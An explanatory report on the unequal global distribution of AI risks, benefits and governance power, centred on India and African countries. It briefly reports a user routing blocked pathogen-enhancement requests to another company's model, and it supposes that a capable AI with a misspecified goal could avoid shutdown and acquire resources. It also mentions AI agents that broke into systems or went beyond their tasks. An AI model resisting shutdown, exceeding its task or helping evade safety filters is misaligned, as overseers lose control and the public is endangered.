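# Global Equity in Exposure to AI Risks: India and Other Non-Western Countries

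## Who builds frontier AI, who is exposed to it, and what equity means here

Global equity in exposure to AI risks concerns how the dangers of AI are distributed among countries, and whether that distribution is fair given who builds and benefits from the technology. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. People in almost every other country use those systems, compete with them for work, or deal with others who use them. Their governments have little control over how the companies train and release the systems. India is the most populous of these countries. It has more ChatGPT users than the United States, a software services industry that AI could help or displace, and a government that wants a larger role in making the rules for AI.

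Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are some months behind. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without asking the developer.

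The Global South is the loose group of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Some authors prefer the term "Global Majority", which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses for countries with a history of economic marginalisation whose people have been treated as ethnic minorities. The paper includes China, which produces frontier models, so the North–South divide does not separate the countries that build frontier AI from the rest.

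### Where the computing power and the money are

Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where those chips go. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

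Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even these companies depend on a foreign supplier, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Private investment looks even more lopsided. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cite a world total of $344.7 billion for 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion of it, or 83%, compared with $12.4 billion for China and $5.9 billion for Britain. The Chinese figure probably understates what China spends, because state funds do much of the investing there, as Heffernan (2026) also points out in *United States vs China*. Heffernan, who writes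 for an investors' site, quotes a Goldman Sachs projection of capital spending in 2026 of about $764 billion by the five American giants and $102 billion by China's main technology firms. That ratio of roughly seven to one is close to Epoch's ratio for computing power and far below the 23 to one in private investment. The gap in model quality is smaller again. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US is about six and a half months ahead.

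Western AI production is mostly American. Writers on this subject often say more broadly that "the West" controls AI, as Okolo and Raji do, naming the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. But British AI investment is about a fiftieth of the American sum, and as of May 2025 Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in large AI computing clusters, by Epoch AI's count. A ministry in Berlin that wants the strongest available model has to buy it from a foreign company, as a ministry in New Delhi does. This dependence is less of a disadvantage for Germany, because it is richer and belongs to the European Union, whose AI law binds companies that want to sell there.

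### India as user, host and builder

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly users in India, its second-largest market. India was also the second-largest market for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*. By November, India had passed the United States in weekly ChatGPT users, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in an interview covered in NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?*. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said the number of users had doubled since January but gave no total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). If the January figure was close to February's, the total would now be around 200 million a week.

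Low prices explain part of this. OpenAI launched a cheap plan, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month (under $5) and then made it free for a year. The offer covered Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, according to *周活全球第一*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, so the first free years ran out just as Singh was describing how hard it is to get Indian users to pay. Google has gone further by offering its Gemini AI Pro plan free for 18 months through Jio, a telecoms company with more than 500 million subscribers, starting with those aged 18 to 25, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as OpenAI's Second-Largest Market with 100 Million Weekly ChatGPT Users*. Nobody yet knows how many people will keep using these plans once they have to pay.

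The national total also obscures differences within India. In April, Business Standard's *India among most advanced AI markets, leads in coding, data use* covered OpenAI's own analysis, which found that sophisticated use was concentrated in a few large cities and that the Delhi area had the most users. About 65% of Indians were online in 2024. Singh told interviewers that English is not the main language of most Indians.

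Much of the computing infrastructure behind this use is abroad. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in Mint's *The great compute buildout*. That capacity is growing fast, from about 375 megawatts in 2020 to nearly 1,800 by mid-2026, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced more than $50 billion of further investment. But a country can host data centres without owning them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) traces which countries hold which positions in the AI supply chain. Swiss companies have links to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have a link to one, while Vietnam hosts four. The report cautions that neither having companies linked to an activity nor hosting it gives a government control by itself.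 India's building boom is making it more like Vietnam, with more foreign-owned activity on its soil.

The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The five American giants were on course to spend more than that on an average day in 2026. By June the Mission had a shared pool of more than 45,000 GPUs, and by August 237 projects had used it at subsidised rates, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. If each GPU in the Indian pool counted as one H100, the pool would be about a quarter of one per cent of that capacity. Private companies in India own more GPUs, and the Mission also funds some Indian models, but researchers without a corporate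 budget have this pool to work with.

India's IT services industry, which includes Infosys, Wipro and Tata Consultancy Services, is worth about $300 billion, according to The Decoder. These companies write and maintain software for clients, many of them foreign. An American bank can therefore reduce incomes in Bengaluru by using an AI model for its routine coding, even if nobody in Bengaluru uses the model.

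### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A programmer who loses a contract and a student who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice have both come to harm from AI, by different routes. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes have a vocabulary for comparing such cases. A hazard is the event or process that can cause harm, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a line of work. Exposure is the number of people or systems the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how much harm it does to those it reaches, given their defences and their means of recovery. As a rough formula:

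expected harm = probability of the hazard × number of people exposed × average harm to each

Different actors can change different parts of a risk. An AI company that trains its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks lowers the probability of an attack. A national agency that helps hospitals restore their systems lowers the harm to each patient, but it can do little about the probability, which depends on companies and attackers elsewhere.

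A disruption to the supply of chips could affect countries unequally. Both the United States and China rely on semiconductors from Taiwan. Epoch AI modelled a disruption there by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to such shocks. The modelled disruption is hypothetical, and the ratio does not distinguish how much of each economy would be affected from how severe the damage would be.

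Cai and Guan's figures for Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates help distinguish how many people an attack reaches from how much it harms each of them. Suppose the same AI-assisted attack shuts down online payments in both countries. It would directly reach a far larger share of people in the Emirates, where practically everyone is online, than in Rwanda, where about 32% are. But the Emirates has 57 data centres and a great deal of money to restore the service. Rwanda has three data centres, so each Rwandan who depends on the service may well wait longer and lose more. Because expected harm depends on the number of people reached multiplied by the harm to each, it would roughly triple if Rwanda connected the rest of its population without improving its defences.

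### Risk, benefit and a say in the rules

Countries can be unequal in the risk their people bear, the benefit they receive, and their say in the rules. Here, "rules" means laws, technical standards, and the policies that AI companies set for themselves.

The risks and benefits of AI tend to rise together because both depend on access. A student who takes up a free subscription gains a tutor but is also exposed to its confidently stated mistakes. But AI can also harm people who don't use it. A programmer in Bengaluru can lose work to a model, and a villager who has never been online can miss a pension payment because government software wrongly flagged the claim.

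Using AI widely or governing it well at home does not guarantee a country a say in the rules for frontier AI. India has more ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI's managers in San Francisco still decide what the model will refuse to do, and officials in Washington decide which chips may leave the United States. Rwanda's cabinet approved Africa's first national AI policy in 2023, and the country has the highest governance score in sub-Saharan Africa on an index of government readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights. But two thirds of Rwandans are offline, so few can benefit directly from what the policy covers. The score also measures how well Rwanda can govern AI at home, and is little evidence of its influence over companies or treaties abroad. People in the United Arab Emirates benefit more widely, with 54% using generative AI, but the country also relies on foreign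 partners for its main chips and models.

Equity does not require countries to have equal risk, equal benefit or an equal say in governance. A country whose people adopted AI early, gained a great deal and ran more risk as a result has not obviously suffered an injustice. The case for injustice is much stronger where people bear risks from systems that benefit them little and that they had no part in governing. Authors differ on the remedy. Okolo and Raji want resources redistributed and Global Majority countries to participate meaningfully in the bodies that make the rules. Cai and Guan think participation achieves little until a government can test a model or run its own procurement, and they describe inclusion as "not seats at the table but capability provision". The two demands are compatible in principle, but a ministry with a small staff has to choose which to work on first.

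### Four kinds of country in the Global South

These differences make it misleading to speak of the Global South as one bloc. Cai and Guan sort its countries into four types by capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) and by what their governments mainly want from AI policy.

*Development-first* countries, which include most members of the African Union, have limited capability and see AI mainly as a way to improve farming, health care and schooling. *Rule-balancing* countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, have moderate capability and use voluntary regional guidelines to avoid committing to American, European or Chinese rules. *Sovereignty-shaping* countries have large markets, capital or diplomatic influence, and try to develop some of their own computing power and rules. *External-embedding* countries, such as the Pacific island states, have little AI industry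 and few specialist regulators, and largely adopt rules that others have written.

| Type | Country | Government AI readiness (rank of 195) | Population online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Kenya | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Development-first | Ghana | 78 | 72% | 8 |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia | 46 | 73% | 198 |
| Rule-balancing | Malaysia | 38 | 98% | 115 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India | 27 | 65% | 296 |
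| Sovereignty-shaping | United Arab Emirates | 19 | 100% | 57 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Egypt | 52 | 75% | 13 |
| External-embedding | Uruguay | 55 | 92% | 10 |
| External-embedding | Cambodia | 118 | 68% | 10 |

The numbers come from Oxford Insights, the UN's telecommunications agency and a commercial directory of data centres. Counting data centres is a crude measure. By Cai and Guan's figures, China has about 369, fewer than Germany, though it has far more AI computing power. The categories also don't fit every country well. Uruguay is classed as having a weak capability base, yet it ranks close to Egypt on readiness and has a much larger share of its people online. Egypt counts as sovereignty-shaping with fewer data centres than Kenya. Governments' stated aims seem to have weighed heavily in such cases. Cai and Guan also work at a Chinese university and describe China's AI diplomacy warmly,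 so their account of the great powers calls for more caution than the table, which is built on other people's data.

India falls in the sovereignty-shaping group. Within this group, Cai and Guan distinguish countries that mainly try to shape the international agenda (India and Brazil) from those that use energy wealth to become regional computing hubs (the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia). They consider India's capability the most comprehensive in the Global South. Its weak points are that a third of its population is offline and that it relies on foreign chips and frontier models. Ghana has far less industry but a larger share of its people online.

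Cai and Guan see a tension for this group between speaking for the South and pursuing national advantage. Indian diplomats can argue for affordable computing power on behalf of poorer countries while their government offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 to serve the world from Indian data centres. Kenya and Ghana might benefit from India's advocacy, but they would also like to host some of the data centres India is trying to attract.

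## The case that severe risks reach every country, so all should press for safety

Some researchers and commentators in Africa and India argue that the gravest dangers of AI would reach their countries no matter where the model was built. They want their governments to press American and Chinese developers for safety now, before the companies have decided how the most powerful systems will work. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make this case at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They focus on AI that can do economically valuable work at or above human level, and say that "being concerned about AI in a general way" isn't enough.

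### How the danger would cross borders

People who hold this view usually worry about misuse of AI to make weapons, loss of human control over AI, and extreme concentration of power.

In *Taming ‘unsupervised children’*, an Indian newspaper column, Gopal picks out five attempts to speed up work on harmful biological agents from Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. All five were thwarted. One user wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that circulates in India, spread more easily and evade immunity. When Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, the user took them to a competitor's model. One careful company therefore can't prevent such misuse alone, and a modified virus could infect people who have never heard of either company.

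Loss of control could begin with an ordinary training error. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward can be badly specified, and human evaluators sometimes approve bad answers by mistake. The model may then learn a goal slightly different from the intended one. Abungu and colleagues warn that a very capable system with such a goal might avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because both would help it reach almost any goal. They think this could, at worst, end in mass death or human extinction.

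AI could concentrate power in a few countries, or in a few people within a country. Ajay Kumar's *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026) treats control of superintelligence by just two countries as a separate danger from the technology itself. Within a country, a ruler with obedient AI would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Abungu and colleagues consider this especially dangerous where courts are weak and authoritarian rule ended recently.

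National rules offer limited protection against any of this. If a government blocks a dangerous model, people will still reach it through virtual private networks, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure and supply chains, and countries that adopt systems built elsewhere are the most vulnerable.

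Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction before the decade ends, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the fears are overblown. Gopal reports that Martin believes the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did no real harm and that established security principles can contain them. His view is reasonable for the break-ins but has little bearing on biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

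### The argument from consent

The ethical argument can be set out in steps:

1. A company that trains a frontier model creates some chance of severe harm to people everywhere.
2. Most of those people never agreed to bear that risk.
3. They receive little of the profit.
4. They can't vote for the governments that could restrain the company.
5. Imposing a serious risk on people under these conditions wrongs them, unless there is a good justification.
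6. Without one, those people and their governments have a legitimate complaint and may demand that the company reduce the risk.

The complaint holds even if no disaster happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a very heavy transport. If the owners send the transport across without reinforcing the bridge, and the bridge holds, most people would still say the owners decided wrongly.

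The step about consent is harder to defend than it looks. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town. Requiring everyone's actual consent fails similarly, because any resident could veto everyone else's driving. So a farmer in Bihar can't have a right to be free of every risk that a Californian company creates, and the same is true of a Californian exposed to risks from Indian factories.

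The obvious defence of the AI companies is that railways, pesticides and aircraft also put strangers at risk, and most of the world is better off because introducing them did not require every stranger's consent.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a test that allows ordinary innovation without permitting every risk. Under this test, each person has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, but that right can give way when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that works to the person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

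AI meets this test unevenly. A student in Delhi with a free chatbot subscription gets something in return for the risk. So might a villager who has never been online, if AI helps produce a cheaper medicine. But the student agreed only to use a product, not to let its maker build a far more powerful successor. The villager agreed to nothing and has no comparable risk to impose on the company. Whether the exchange is fair depends partly on how widely the benefits spread, so the argument from consent weakens as access improves.

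Frontier AI also differs from most innovation in the size of the possible loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 with seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100. Applied to eight billion people, even the managers' target would mean 80,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate is at least 10,000 times that target. Ordinary innovation also allows people to respond to failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault, courts award compensation and engineers build a safer aircraft, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

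Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, though. Nobody can estimate the risk of superintelligence from past records, as engineers do with a familiar valve. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", a rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. The principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence, because the worst case is so bad. The paper also argues that states have an international legal obligation to regulate it. But a rule that delayed useful AI would also delay its benefits to people in poor countries.

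### What a claim to a say amounts to

The idea behind the voting step is what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that a person without a say is likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

Taken literally, the principle would give too many people a say. American interest rates affect Indian borrowers, and Indian limits on rice exports affect families in West Africa, but few people think that foreigners should vote on either. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected, and that decision is itself political. The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people bound by a set of rules. It would give Indians less of a say, since American law on AI development mostly binds companies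 in America. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory, and *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither works for every case.

Miller suggests considering together where a decision applies, who takes part in it, and which issues are on the agenda. This allows the claim to be kept narrow. Kenyans have no evident right to vote on OpenAI's prices or its choice of office, but they have a much better claim to be heard on whether a company may release a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Even then, the literature supports something short of a veto, perhaps a right to see the safety evidence, to have independent experts check it, and to take part in setting the limits.

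### Why the same epidemic kills unequally

A disaster that reaches every country may not harm them all equally. In the terms used for floods and earthquakes, nearly every country would be exposed to an AI-assisted epidemic, but some would be far more vulnerable than others. COVID-19 is the best recent precedent.

Countries entered the COVID-19 pandemic with unequal hospital capacity. In April 2020 the World Health Organization counted about five intensive-care beds per million people across 43 African countries, while Germany had roughly 340. The African COVID-19 Critical Care Outcomes Study (2021) followed critically ill patients in ten countries and found that 48% died within 30 days, compared with a global average of about 32%.

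Vaccines then reached rich countries first. By the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed for 20% coverage. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that if every low-income country had reached that target, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries in the first year of vaccination.

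The Serum Institute in Pune, India, was COVAX's main early supplier. When a devastating second wave hit India in spring 2021, the government halted most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. African countries that had counted on Indian doses went without. Even a major producer that sincerely advocates for the Global South may put its own people first in an emergency.

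The death toll from COVID-19 did not closely follow national income. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Lower-middle-income countries, including India, had 53% of these deaths and a little over two fifths of the world's people. The WHO estimated 4.7 million for India alone, about ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. But low-income countries had only 4% of the deaths, with about 9% of the population. Incomplete death records may explain some of this gap. Age explains much more of it, since COVID-19 killed mainly older people and low-income countries have young populations.

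Poor countries had one big advantage against COVID-19 in 2020, which was their young populations. They would lose it if an engineered virus killed people of all ages, as it might, and they would still have few hospital beds and wait longest for a vaccine. Abungu and colleagues consider mass death in the Global South particularly unjust when richer countries developed the technology behind it and get most of the benefits.

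### How far African governments have taken this up

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for Africa to have its own safety institutions. It draws on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looked for government frameworks, government actions and non-government initiatives on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. The index found evidence of at least one of these in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed, and of all three only in Kenya. The data cover November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss more recent work such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

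The paper proposes a five-point plan:

1. Governments base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to harm.
2. An African AI Safety Institute tests locally developed models, studies risks in the region and seeks enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and public campaigns teach people how AI works and where it fails.
4. An early-warning system detects deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
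5. The African Union holds an annual forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

Most of the plan deals with harms that are already visible. The parts most relevant to severe risks are the institute, which could check companies' safety claims, and the forum, which could let 55 governments negotiate together with technology providers. Under the heading "loss of control", the paper mainly covers autonomous drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might seize military AI. It doesn't work through the case of a model escaping its developer. The paper also calls for a voice in global safety policy, but its idea of safety is much broader than preventing catastrophe.

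In July 2026, Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined what African governments themselves say. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten governments and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union, and rated each for its emphasis on development and on safety. All 13 national documents scored high on development. Safety varied much more:

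| Attention to safety | National strategies (13 countries) | Speeches and statements (10 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

These ratings cover safety of every kind, including privacy, bias and disinformation. Iluobe and Selvan separate such "proximate" risks from "structural" ones, which include concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. They find that sustained discussion of structural risks is "largely absent", though Morocco goes further than any other country on the risks of advanced AI. They don't report how many documents mention structural risks, so it is unclear how rare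 such discussion is.

The finding also depends on where the paper draws the line between proximate and structural concerns. It treats data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, which Kenya's strategy discusses, as proximate, but they could as easily count as concentrated power and dependence, which it classes as structural. The finding is most convincing for loss of control. It also describes only what governments say in public. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety while its speeches rate low, which suggests that a strategy is weak evidence of what leaders care about.

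### Indian advocates

In India, calls for action on severe risks come mostly from commentators. These calls intensified in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress.

Kumar, in his Business Standard column, wants India to write rules with capability thresholds, so that testing and oversight requirements become stricter as a system grows more powerful. He compares this with biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser whose Hindustan Times column cites Hubinger, wants India to press for binding standards, outside evaluation of frontier models and disclosure of serious failures.

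In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) proposes that India open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary slowdown, with independent inspectors and a fixed review date. MK doesn't think a government should base policy on one researcher's forecast of extinction, and relies instead on repeated failures that have already happened. MK also points out that the Modi government had not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

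Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect AI executives may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that ignoring the danger from AI could be catastrophic.

### Is the agenda imported?

Critics reply that rich countries' institutions defined "AI safety" around their own fears. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a focus on frontier models and existential risk overlooks harms that people in the Global South already face, such as automated over-policing, exclusion by biometric systems and surveillance of dissidents. It also argues that controls on computing power, adopted in the name of security, hold back local developers and leave them dependent on foreign services.

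A related objection is that some countries lack the staff and money to work on AI safety. A health ministry that can't fill its nursing posts has a strong case for leaving superintelligence to others. Iluobe and Selvan describe this as treating AI safety like a luxury good, which a country buys once it has met its basic needs. They also quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has questioned whether Africa should even be talking about AI while it lacks electricity.

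They answer that the most important risks for Africa are already present, naming disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. Those risks justify regulating AI now, but they do little to justify spending an official's time on loss of control, which was the subject of the objection. Their argument about dependence is stronger. Contracts, infrastructure and technical standards are hard to reverse, so a government that waits until it is richer may have fewer choices left.

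Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer, replies more directly in Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that India may not be building frontier models, but it can become the victim of one. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but it does affect which remedies governments choose, and staying out of the discussion makes imported remedies more likely. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 column, warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

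The objection about scarce officials is stronger against some measures than others. Disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity would save lives in an ordinary epidemic as well as an AI-assisted one, so a health ministry could want them without believing in superintelligence. Testing frontier models takes rare specialists and a lot of computing power, so it makes little sense for every small country to attempt it alone. A shared African institute would pool both. India has more specialists and could do some testing itself, though in late July 2026 its government still described its AI Safety Institute as being established.

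The complaint about computing power also applies to some policies more than others. A rule that required safety tests only above a very high computing threshold would not affect most Indian and African developers, while export controls on chips can hurt them directly. MK accepts that a slowdown could preserve the American and Chinese lead, and so wants India to demand wider access to AI, public computing power and local-language systems as part of any deal.

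## The case that being left out of AI is the greater risk

Many officials and economists in developing countries fear getting too little AI more than they fear AI that is too powerful. They worry about ordinary losses, such as a clinic continuing to miss diagnoses or a small firm being unable to match a foreign rival's prices. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, says in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much".

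### What a country loses by arriving late

The argument starts with productivity. If firms elsewhere use AI to do the same work in fewer hours, a firm without it has to accept lower profits or lose customers. Over time, countries that are slow to adopt AI may also have less room to create skilled, well-paid jobs, a danger the World Bank calls "premature de-professionalization".

The gap in use is already wide. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North use AI tools, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, and that use has grown nearly twice as fast in the North. These estimates are less precise than the decimals imply. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), they rely partly on data from more than a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft adjusts to account for other devices. The estimates for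 India and Kenya depend heavily on that adjustment because many people there go online only by phone.

Forecasts of the gain deserve even less trust. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts the possible gain for Africa at $1.2 trillion by 2030, or about 6% of its GDP. But Africa's yearly output is about $3 trillion, so $1.2 trillion would be closer to 40%, unless the sum covers many years. The figures appear to come from a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that also covered Oceania and much of Asia.

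Rules written for rich countries could add to the loss if they require audits, because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. If an audit costs $100,000, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but 20% for a start-up in Pune that brings in $500,000. The start-up may give up on the product, and the farmers or patients who would have used it would go without it.

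### Who makes the case

India's finance ministry worries about these fixed costs too. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey for 2025–26, warns that obligations which large firms in rich countries can absorb might stifle smaller Indian ones. But it recommends that the government pace adoption, because rapid deployment could displace workers before the economy creates other jobs for them, while delay could leave firms stuck at low productivity. The government would start with experiments and impose binding duties only where the risks are greatest.

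The ministry's economists also think India would waste money by trying to build frontier models. They prefer small models for particular jobs, which can run on a phone or an ordinary computer, and they point to Indian projects that screen for breast cancer with thermal imaging and warn Himalayan villages of landslides. They do not think cheap subscriptions to American chatbots would be enough, and write that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all" (quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*).

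Some Indian commentators want lighter regulation than the ministry does. *In the AI age, India has four advantages few countries can match*, a June 2026 column in the Indian Express, praises a policy of building first and governing what emerges, and counts India's light regulation as an advantage over countries with stricter rules.

At the United Nations, the argument is more about money and power. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants financing for infrastructure, compulsory sharing of technology, and freedom for each country to write rules that suit it. It adds that access isn't inclusion if a country can't build the skills to use the technology.

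At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said that ChatGPT subscriptions at about $20 a month were too expensive for many Kenyans (Outlook Business, *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models*, 2026). A subscription costs roughly a tenth of monthly GDP per person in Kenya, compared with about 0.3% in the United States. Thigo asked companies to set lower prices for poorer countries. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, told the same audience that India supplies nearly a third of the data global companies use to refine their language models, and warned that those companies could sell the improved models back to the Global South at high prices.

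### How India answered the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, nine days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, officials at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told reporters that India had no reason to pause its research. They said India was not at the frontier and was working on applications and models for its own people. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that they were still concerned about safety and were tightening the rules on how soon and in what detail companies must report cyber incidents, including cases where an AI agent goes beyond its task.

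Indian analysts and executives mostly agreed that being left out of AI is the greater risk, but for different reasons. Venkatesan argued that Indian restraint would not stop foreign firms from selling AI to Indian customers, so it would only hold back Indian firms and workers, and hurt small and informal businesses most. Achyuta Ghosh, of the advisory firm HFS Research, told CNA that foreign clients already expect faster and cheaper work from Indian IT companies and could take their contracts elsewhere.

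Sridhar Vembu, a founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants India to invest in basic research across many fields, according to Kumari in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. Pratyush Kumar, a founder of Sarvam, which trains Indian language models, wants faster development for security. He expects hostile users to get hold of more capable AI and thinks India needs its own defences.

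Amodei wanted companies to slow the development of more powerful models, which would leave a hospital in Chennai free to use the existing ones. Much of this argument therefore doesn't apply to his proposal. A slowdown would still hurt India if it delayed models that Indians would have used, or if governments restricted access during it. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* raises the possibility of restricted access, but also suggests that India could use the time to become an alternative supplier. Indian developers such as Sarvam might have a more direct complaint if the limits applied to them. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, and the company plans one with a trillion.

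Other critics distrust the people calling for restraint. In *Kicking down the AI ladder*, published in The New Indian Express in June, two Indian researchers complained that the loudest of these people had built AI without restraint themselves. They compare the proposed AI rules with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons but let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. India refused to sign, built a bomb, and won an exemption from nuclear trade restrictions in 2008. The researchers want India to supply something that other countries need so that it can bargain over the terms of global AI rules, not reject them. Their comparison is a good reason to demand a fair deal, but it has no bearing on how dangerous frontier models are.

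### What field trials have found

The promise of AI is easiest to see in health care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing, but can ignore the advice. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect.

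*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics after the company randomly gave the tool to half its clinicians. Doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits.

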